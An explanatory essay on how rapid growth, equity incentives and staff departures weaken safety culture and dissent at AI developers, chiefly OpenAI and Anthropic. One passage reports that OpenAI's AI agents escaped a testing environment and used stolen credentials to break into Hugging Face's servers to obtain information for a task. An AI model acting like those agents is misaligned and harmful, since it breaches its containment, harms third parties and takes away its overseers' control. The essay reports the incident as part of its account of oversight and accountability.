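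A company's overall retention rate can hide the departures that matter most. By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). If 50 of a company's 1,000 employees know its safety work well, and half of them leave in a year when the company triples in size, their share of the staff falls from 5% to less than 1%, while the overall retention rate barely changes. Half of the founding members of Elon Musk's xAI had also left by February 2026, Tech Brew (2026) reported, whereas Anthropic's October 2026 filing listed seven co-founders who would share control of the company after its planned share offering.

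### How newcomers learn the norms

How much a small share of long-serving staff matters depends on how long newcomers take to learn the company's habits. Suppose a company triples in size steadily each year and keeps 90% of its staff annually. About 74% of the staff will know the habits if learning them takes three months, but only 9% will if it takes two years.

No one has measured how newcomers learn safety norms at an AI developer. The nearest evidence comes from older research on ordinary organizations. In 1979, John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein argued that newcomers who follow someone in the same kind of job tend to take over that person's way of working, including its faults. Newcomers without a predecessor have more freedom to invent, but no one to show them what the organization has learned from its mistakes. A fast-growing AI company constantly creates jobs that nobody has held before,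 so many of its newcomers will have no predecessor.

In a study published in 1991, Jennifer Chatman followed 171 new auditors at eight of the largest American accounting firms. Recruits whose values already matched the firm's adjusted faster and tended to stay longer, which supports hiring for shared values. Their experience after joining also mattered, since auditors who spent more time with mentors and at the firm's social events ended up closer to its values. But these were old, large firms with plenty of senior people to act as mentors, while a company in the bottom row of the table has to mentor new hires with far fewer.

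A computer model of hiring, socialization and turnover, also published in 1991, gives some theoretical reason for optimism. In the model, built by J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll, a culture could settle into a stable state despite fast growth. New members were more open to influence than old ones, and people who fitted badly were more likely to leave. It is unclear whether either is true of a particular AI company. Someone who fits badly may stay for the shares, and the person who leaves may be the one who took the founders' original concern most seriously. A culture could also stabilize in a form the founders didn't want.

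Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Dario Amodei as saying he spends a third of his time, perhaps 40%, on the company's culture. At a biweekly meeting, he speaks to the staff for about an hour from a three- or four-page document, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. He also answers questions in a chat channel during the week. He tries to avoid corporate language and to admit problems. He believes the company has done extremely well at making sure that "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason".

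A talk can reach 2,500 people as easily as 25, so this may well be the best use of a chief executive's time once a company is too large for its founders to mentor staff themselves. Staff learn from it what Amodei thinks and how he reasons, but to learn how a careful colleague handles an ambiguous test result, they have to be there to see it. The faith he described in February 2026 also fits awkwardly with the doubts about newer employees that Axios reported in August, though the Axios report rests on one anonymous source.

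### When shared values replace checking

If Amodei is right about that faith, it also creates a risk, because people who trust their colleagues' motives may feel that checking their work is unnecessary or rude. The engineer's colleagues knew he cared about the chemist's worry, but his concern did not affect how likely he was to leave a bug in the filter.

In a 2004 study of 71 self-managing teams of MBA students, Claus Langfred found that members of high-trust teams were less inclined to monitor each other. High-trust teams performed better than others when individuals had little autonomy, but worse when individuals worked largely on their own. Student assignments differ greatly from dangerous-capability tests, but researchers at small AI developers often have a great deal of autonomy, the condition under which high-trust teams performed worse.

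Sharing beliefs can also make it harder to discover that they are wrong. In another computer model from 1991, James March showed that an organization could end up with more accurate beliefs if its new members adopted the accepted view slowly, because it had time to learn from them while they still disagreed. A company that socializes new hires quickly and thoroughly to protect its founders' values therefore also loses the disagreement most likely to correct those values.

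Hiring for shared concern about risk reduces some disagreements more than others. Two employees who both fear a catastrophe can disagree fiercely about whether a filter is good enough. They are less likely to disagree about whether their company should build powerful AI at all, since someone who thinks no company should would probably not have applied. Anthropic can use its interview to identify people who would accept losing their shares if the company stopped for safety reasons, but nearly everyone it interviews already thinks the company should build powerful AI.

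Oliver Habryka, who helped run an office in Berkeley for people working on catastrophic risks, made a related criticism from outside. In messages from January 2023, which he and Ben Pace published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he summarized Anthropic's plan as being the good guys, doing a lot of work on AI capabilities to earn a seat at the table, and then being more careful and reasonable than everyone else when AI became really dangerous. He did not think this was bound to fail, but he said it relied heavily on trusting the company's leaders, and that he had only "marginally better ability" to tell their moral character from that of FTX's leaders.

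FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had collapsed two months earlier, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud. Its leaders had belonged to some of the same circles as Habryka and many people at Anthropic, and had talked about doing good on a large scale. Without accusing Anthropic of fraud, Habryka argued that sharing a community's values and speaking about them well had turned out to be poor evidence of character, even for people who thought they knew the FTX leadership. It is just as poor for an interviewer who meets a candidate for an hour.

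Defenders of Anthropic can reply that its leaders have to keep the trust of employees who were chosen for caring about risk. A chief executive who abandoned safety would face a staff more likely to notice, argue and leave than one hired only for talent. This is probably the best reply, because it makes shared values a limit on the leaders. That limit fails if employees defer to the founders because the founders seem to share their values. It also weakens each time an unhappy employee leaves instead of staying to argue. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote of pressures to "set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew. His resignation made his concern public but left one fewer person inside the company to resist the pressures he described.

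Anthropic can also point to checks that do not depend on anyone's character. Its share-offering documents describe a Long-Term Benefit Trust that generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, and whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. So Habryka's description of Anthropic's plan as resting on its leaders' goodness is less accurate now than it was in early 2023. But the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to ordinary shareholders, and Mowshowitz reads the documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

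If that reading is right, the culture interview helps decide who could oppose the founders. The founders would need the employees' support to overrule the trust, and Anthropic gives employees a special class of stock with votes on certain limited matters. Staff who care about risk for their own reasons might refuse, but those who care mainly because they admire the founders would be much less likely to. An interviewer who asks about the mission could easily mistake one kind of employee for the other.

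## Raising concerns without a formal channel

Hiring people who care about risk limits a company's leaders only if those people object when they disagree. In a small company they can object without a formal procedure. If the chemist at the imaginary forty-person company thinks Friday is too soon for a release, she can tell the chief executive at the coffee machine or write in the company chat that the model isn't ready. Everyone will read the chat message, so the chief executive will find it awkward to ignore.

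A formal channel might be a hotline, or a named officer who has to reply within a set time. Raising a concern informally, such as in the company chat, is faster and works better for vague worries. People who use a hotline typically have to say which rule someone has broken, but a chemist may only have a feeling that some of the model's answers are too helpful. However, nobody has to reply to her in the chat, she can't object anonymously, and no procedure protects her if the chief executive takes it badly.

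### What speaking up depends on

The chemist needs access to someone who can change the decision. A chief executive who spends five hours a week on unplanned conversations has seven and a half minutes for each of 40 employees, but only 18 seconds for each of 1,000. A chat channel still reaches everyone at a company of 1,000, but objecting in front of that many people, most of them strangers, takes more nerve, and a busy chief executive can more easily miss the message.

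She also has to believe that objecting won't hurt her. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School studies psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can raise problems without being punished. In a 1996 study, she compared medication errors in eight hospital units and expected the better-run units to have fewer, but they reported more. An observer who did not know the error figures then visited the units and found that staff in those with many reported errors discussed mistakes openly, while staff elsewhere feared blame. The better units had probably hidden fewer mistakes, although eight units is a tiny sample and Edmondson could not count unreported errors. The chief executive of an AI company similarly can't tell from a quiet chat channel whether staff are content or afraid.

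Edmondson's best-known study, from 1999, covered 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Members answered questions such as whether their team held mistakes against people, and people outside each team rated its work. Psychologically safer teams asked for help and discussed errors more, and teams that did this performed better. The survey could not establish whether safety or good performance came first, since success may also make a team feel safe.

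Status also affects how safe people feel speaking up. In 2006 Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson published a survey of 1,440 staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns. Doctors generally felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. Status made less difference in units whose leaders invited other people's views. A growing AI company creates similar differences when it adds managers and senior titles, so its leaders have to ask for objections they once heard unprompted. However, the survey measured how safe people felt speaking up within their own teams, and an employee who speaks freely to her two closest colleagues may still say nothing to an executive she has met twice.

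An employee who isn't afraid to raise a concern may still stay silent if she expects no result. When Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a problem with a superior. A quarter gave futility as a reason, about as many as mentioned fear of retaliation. The chemist knows that objecting works because she saw the engineer write the filter. In a company of 1,000, the head of research might change a plan because of her objection without her hearing about it, and she would reasonably conclude that objecting was pointless.

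### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of what people do when an organization they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or try to change things by complaining or arguing, which he calls voice. People are more likely to use voice if they think it will work, and more likely to leave if they have somewhere good to go. Loyalty, an attachment to the organization, keeps them there long enough to try voice. A loyal member may therefore argue more than an indifferent one, and her arguments carry more weight because she might leave.

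Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality, and would argue hardest for it, tend to leave first. On the Nigerian railways, customers who might have forced improvements switched to lorries instead, and the service stayed bad. AI safety researchers also have good alternatives, because rival companies want to hire them. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, it lost several people who were likely to object to its later decisions.

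People can combine leaving with speaking out by resigning publicly. Tech Brew counted at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI who were "loud quitting" in one week of February 2026, one of them with an opinion article in the *New York Times*. Their reasons varied. A public resignation can embarrass a company, but each person can do it only once.

Staying to argue has its own danger. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the government. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. The same could happen to the chemist if she objects to every release. Her colleagues may start to see her objections as a normal step before launch, and even feel reassured that somebody raised the concerns.

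### How growth and money change the incentives

When several people notice the same problem, each may wait for someone else to mention it, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n people notice a problem, each values having it raised at b, and whoever raises it personally loses c by doing so. If each person stays silent with probability q, a person who speaks gets b − c, while a person who stays silent gets b only if someone else speaks, which is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average. In equilibrium the two are equal, so qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The chance that nobody speaks is then qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

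| People who notice | Nobody speaks, if the cost is a fifth of the benefit | Nobody speaks, if the cost is two-fifths of the benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4% | 16% |
| 10 | 17% | 36% |
| 100 | 20% | 40% |

In this model, doubling what a person stands to lose by speaking up matters much more than going from 10 witnesses to 100. Experiments also give some reason to doubt that more witnesses make silence more likely. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith found in 2017 that individuals in larger groups volunteered less often, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. If real companies are like this, growth does more harm by giving people more to lose than by adding bystanders.

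Raising a concern can become much more expensive for an employee as the company succeeds. An early employee who quarrels with the founders of an unproven start-up may lose her job and some shares that will probably be worth nothing. If the company succeeds, the shares she stands to lose could be worth a fortune. Employees usually earn their equity over several years and give up the unvested part if they leave early. For someone with $2 million still to vest, an objection that carries a 10% risk of dismissal has an expected cost of $200,000. Employees who have already sold shares may feel freer to object than before, since they can afford to lose the job, but most recent hires won't have had the chance to sell.

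### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that people leaving OpenAI were asked to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned the month before, had refused to sign, and thought that this would cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

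OpenAI was a private company, so former employees could generally sell their holdings only in sales that it organized. This gave the company power over them long after they had left. Because of the secrecy clause, someone who had signed could not warn friends still at the company about the arrangement, even in casual conversation. Friends who heard no criticism from her could easily assume she had none.

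Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision, should have known, and was embarrassed. *Vox* then published company documents from April 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. The signature does not prove that he had read the relevant clauses. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, said the company had noticed the problem about a month before the article. Within a week of Piper's report, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel vested equity. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had promised in return not to criticize them.

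Anthropic had also banned criticism in some of its severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said this conflicted with the company's mission and that people who had signed were free to speak about it. Such clauses are common in American severance agreements, and a young company may well copy one from a lawyer's template without considering how it affects safety. OpenAI's threat to equity that people had already earned was much more unusual.

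### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from DeepMind, published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories argued that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they mainly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

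The full text, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted, asked companies to accept four principles:

- They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money people had earned.
- They would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- They would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
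- They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

Companies can reasonably object to the last principle because it would let an angry employee decide for herself when the other routes had failed. The principle that protects trade secrets is also hard to apply, because in frontier AI the detail that makes a warning convincing may be the one a competitor would most like to have.

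All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Two weeks earlier, the company had withdrawn its threat to former employees' equity, but these current employees evidently still did not feel safe being named. OpenAI responded that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

When many employees sign an open letter, it is harder for an employer to single anyone out. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that in July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about gaining the option to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it. The letter was a success for speaking up collectively, but it is poor evidence that staff could safely sign one their employers opposed.

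### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident at Hugging Face. OpenAI had revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate independently, and METR published its report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

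On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had already asked why OpenAI gave METR data from only a limited period, and whether OpenAI had refused any request from METR or from Redwood Research, another safety organization.

OpenAI said on 1 October that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. On 9 October it wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*). The company described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did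 not publish details of the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The three researchers describe different circumstances. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a meeting, the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out.

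Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had received this access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove it, but IT did not. The executive's messages appeared unlabeled in her own inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. According to the letter, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

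Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that humans can follow a model's written reasoning well enough to catch misbehaviour. The letter says he discussed this work with directors and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three because they put safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

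They sent the four-page letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI and published it on 8 October. In it, they deny leaking information for a 1 September article in *The Information* about whether OpenAI's Astra model would be harder to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo and say that nobody at OpenAI raised this with them.

They were most concerned about the people who remained. They said staff had been able to raise concerns, disagree openly and consult outside experts, but that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to do so. If OpenAI could suddenly dismiss people for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Wang warned in her own post that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

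The three had already left when they wrote this, so they relied on what former colleagues told them, and no one has published a measurement of how freely OpenAI's staff spoke before and after the dismissals. But their claim about fear does not depend on why OpenAI dismissed them. Psychological safety is a belief, and staff who wrongly think the company punished dissent will keep quiet as if it had. OpenAI could reassure staff by publishing its evidence, although this might reveal confidential information or embarrass the three further. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the case as a warning against letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral in the dispute. But the public cannot check either account, which supports part of his argument even if OpenAI's account is true.

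### Unwritten permission and written confidentiality rules

Suppose the imaginary company's chemist shows three of the model's answers to a toxicologist she knows at a university. The toxicologist spots a mistake, and the chief executive thanks the chemist for asking. Her employment contract forbids her to show unreleased model output to outsiders, but nobody mentions that, and soon other staff are consulting friends too. Two years later, a new manager finds one of her emails. Her contract still forbids sharing the output, the chief executive never put his approval in writing, and he may since have left or changed his mind.

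OpenAI's statements and the researchers' letter can both be accurate, because a policy can be clear on paper while colleagues routinely work around it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that internal policies were "being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had followed the norms that governed work with outsiders since OpenAI's early days. OpenAI could reply that a norm of talking to evaluators never included permission to send them everything. Deciding between these positions would require the text of the policies, records of what each person shared or opened, and evidence of how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same, none of which is public.

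A similar dispute had arisen at OpenAI two years earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers. He said he had first checked it for sensitive material, and that asking for such feedback was normal at the time. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

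Aschenbrenner had also written a memo criticizing OpenAI's security and refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter calling on the board to resign. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, found the story troubling if true and complete, but cautioned that it was only Aschenbrenner's side. OpenAI later said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Whoever was right, the dispute was an early sign to OpenAI that staff and managers could disagree about what the unwritten rule allowed.

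The 2026 letter calls for people to keep working in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways" with outsiders, and also urges OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may do so. These requests are compatible if the rules are specific. A single page could have stated what Korbak could send METR, who had to approve anything else, and how to report a mistake. It might have slowed him down a little, but it would have protected him if he followed it and strengthened OpenAI's case if he didn't.

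OpenAI has since written some of these rules. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as assessors. Its protocols cover talking with employees, settling disputes and publishing findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Outsiders can therefore learn about some restrictions without an employee risking her job to reveal them.

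Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet the pledge, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had started the programme voluntarily. An agreement with four organizations also does not cover work like Balesni's, which depended on talking to people at competing companies.

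### Whom California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some AI employees legal protection that does not depend on a founder's goodwill. It bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

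The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside evaluators or journalists, so it offers little help to someone whose employer objects to how she talked to METR.

Few small companies qualify as frontier developers, because the act applies only to those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. With chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, this would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded laboratory with fifty staff could spend that much, but a start-up that builds products on another company's model normally would not. The start-up's staff would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers employers of any size but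 mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, which may not include releasing a model that is slightly too helpful about toxic compounds.

Frontier developers above a revenue threshold must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Small developers are usually exempt. Such a channel would do little to hide an employee's identity at the forty-person company anyway, since a message about toxic compounds could only have come from its one chemist.

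Even at a company the act covers, the protection extends only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who overhears something alarming at lunch probably isn't protected, and neither is a contractor. The chemist might qualify, but she checks models because people know she is careful, and nobody has put that responsibility in writing. If the company dismissed her for objecting, she might first have to prove that managing risk was part of her job.

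## Safety staff whose influence depends on senior allies

A court might doubt that managing risk is part of the chemist's job, but at the imaginary forty-person company she can still delay a release. If she tells the head of research that she needs three more days with the model, he will probably wait, though no document obliges him to. He has worked beside her for two years, and she was right the last time she worried.

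A chemist on the safety staff whom senior colleagues respect can act on a suspicion before she can prove it. A head of research who delays a launch because he respects her judgement is also less likely to look for a loophole than one who delays it because of a rule. But he can stop listening to her without breaking any rule, and if he leaves, his successor will have only her vague worry to weigh against an imminent launch.

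### What the influence consists of

Safety staff need access to the people who decide. Dario Amodei had it when he worked at OpenAI. By his account in the *New Yorker* investigation of Sam Altman, he once found a contract provision that he thought betrayed most of the company's charter, and when Altman denied that it existed, he read it aloud and got a colleague to confirm it. Altman does not remember this. A junior researcher could hardly have had that argument with the chief executive, but even Amodei could only establish what the provision said, because he had no power to remove it.

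Safety staff also need computing power, because much safety research consists of running experiments on models. A researcher at a small company may get it by asking whoever looks after the machines, but as the company grows, she has to compete with product teams when budgets are set and needs someone senior to argue for her.

Safety staff's influence on decisions is harder to see from outside, since leaders seldom record whose advice they took. Altman has been frank about one limit on that influence. When employees raised concerns about OpenAI's work for the Pentagon, he said they might approve of one military operation and oppose another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

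Staff can also get their way by threatening to leave. In OpenAI's early years, Greg Brockman had the idea of playing world powers against each other so that each would feel compelled to fund the company. Executives discussed it with at least one potential donor, but dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a policy adviser there at the time, thought losing staff worried Altman more than the chance of causing a war. The threat seems to have worked, but it would work less well in a bigger company. Five resignations remove a tenth of a staff of 50, but less than 0.2% of a staff of 3,000.

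A safety researcher whose influence depends on a senior ally can lose it if she leaves, if the ally leaves, or if the ally loses his standing with the chief executive. With invented odds of 85% a year for avoiding each of these, and assuming they are independent, she keeps her influence for one year with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, and for two years with probability 0.85⁶, or about 38%. A written veto would survive as long as the company kept the rule and filled the post. In practice, allies often leave or fall out of favour together, which makes her a little more likely to keep all her influence but also more likely to lose it all at once.

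### The departures that produced Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, even though he had personal standing there and, as vice-president of research, formal authority over much of the company's work. Several colleagues left around the same time to found Anthropic with him.

Accounts differ on why Amodei and the others left OpenAI. Some reports say the group had tried to push Altman out over safety, which Anthropic disputes. Amodei's notes from his years at OpenAI, which the *New Yorker* used, run to more than 200 pages, according to Tech Brew. They should be good evidence of what he thought at the time, but much weaker evidence of why each of the others left.

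OpenAI continued its research into alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Jan Leike, who had come from DeepMind, led a new alignment team. The team trained models with human feedback, and also trained models to help people evaluate other models and to do alignment research, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

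OpenAI could hire new researchers more easily than it could replace the experience its earlier staff had shared. Seven people wrote its February 2019 publication on the policy implications of GPT-2. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, left for Anthropic. By the end of October 2024, only Alec Radford was still at OpenAI. A new safety researcher who wanted to know why the company had once held GPT-2 back would have had few people to ask.

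### The Superalignment team and its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member of the company. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, set out a plan to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one and then run it on a vast amount of computing power, so the team could do little without chips.

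The announcement gave the team no power over releases, but OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over the next four years. Leike said at the time that 20% was "not a small amount", as AIwire reported.

According to half a dozen anonymous sources quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never got anything close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

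One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. All three readings are percentages of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller part of the total as the company bought more. The table shows the share of OpenAI's total computing power the work would receive if capacity stayed at the July 2023 level for the first year and then doubled annually.

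| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% each year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% each year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

The *New Yorker* later put the team's actual share at 1–2%, according to a short daily.dev summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. Even that share would technically fit the last row, because OpenAI closed the team ten months into a four-year promise. The announcement had also dedicated the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and said that many teams would contribute. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had not broken its promise. But if it had meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, it would presumably have told the people planning the experiments.

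In November 2023, Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then publicly regretted it. He lost his board seat, never returned to work and, by Kahn's account, had no further part in directing the team. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough "political capital" to win the argument over computing power. Leike remained head of alignment and co-leader of the team, but he no longer had a senior ally.

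Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after that. Another said it had existed from the start. If so, even a co-founder with a board seat could not get the team its chips, and Sutskever's fall explains less than it seems to. Both accounts may be true. The fast-growing number of ChatGPT users may also have made computing power scarcer for everyone at OpenAI. It would help to know how often the company refused requests from research teams whose leaders had stayed on good terms with Altman.

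Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, report that he wrote he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, until they reached "a breaking point". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, summed up Leike's complaint as too few resources and too little say over the company's work.

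OpenAI then closed the team and moved its remaining staff, about 25 people, to other research groups. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. The two sides therefore disagreed about what kind of safety work mattered as well as how much to do, and a larger computing budget would not have settled the first disagreement. Altman later told the *New Yorker* that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder. Where safety staff have influence only through personal standing, that influence depends largely on the chief executive's taste.

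### Later closures and mergers at OpenAI

OpenAI reorganized its safety staff several more times over the next two years. None of these groups had a publicly known veto over releases.

| Group | What happened | Known staff | Main role | Where the work went |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment | Closed, May 2024 | About 25 | Research on controlling future AI | Other research groups |
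| AGI Readiness | Closed, October 2024 | No figure | Policy research and advice to leaders | Several teams |
| Mission Alignment | Closed, early 2026 | 7 | Promoting the company's mission | Other teams |
| Safety systems | Merged with research, July 2026 | No figure | Alignment and dangerous-capability tests | Same teams under a new executive |
| Preparedness | Disputed, July 2026 | No figure | Assessing and containing catastrophic risks | Separate leads for each subject |

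OpenAI's AGI Readiness team depended heavily on Miles Brundage, its senior adviser. He resigned in October 2024 after six years at the company, saying he wanted more independence and that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive. He also felt he had already told the executives and the board a fair amount of what they needed to hear. He did not describe a quarrel, and OpenAI offered to support his later work. The team's economists moved under the new chief economist, and some other projects went to Mission Alignment.

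In his farewell message, Brundage wrote that colleagues were sad to lose someone so willing to raise concerns. He thought they were assuming that speaking up was risky and that only some people could do it, and he urged them to do it themselves. He may have been right about the risks, but he had six years' standing and a job advising executives, which most of his readers lacked. Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards, saying that with Brundage and the team gone, she could pursue safety better from outside. Her close working relationship with him had made her want to stay, and OpenAI could not replace that by reassigning the team's projects.

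Altman had announced Mission Alignment on the day Murati announced her departure, only a month before Brundage left. In early 2026, OpenAI moved the team's seven members elsewhere and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed. Achiam left OpenAI in July, five months later. Platformer describes the team's task as promoting OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, which is quite different from finding technical ways to control it. The team's closure was therefore not a repeat of Superalignment's, although Gizmodo treated Mission Alignment as Superalignment's apparent successor.

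In the same month, Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst, and his work included the tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice-president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that safety had moved under a research leader.

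The chief research officer, Mark Chen, explained that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. The explanation is plausible, and Glaese was already head of alignment, so OpenAI had not handed safety to someone new to the subject. Gizmodo was suspicious of so many exits but found no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to release products sooner. But a shorter release cycle also leaves safety staff less time to persuade anyone. If the chemist needs three days, she is asking for a tenth of a thirty-day schedule but almost a third of a ten-day one.

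The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is partly about wording. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and wrote that no single team now had a complete view of these risks, although nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI replied the next day that it had not disbanded the team, and that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain as head of safety.

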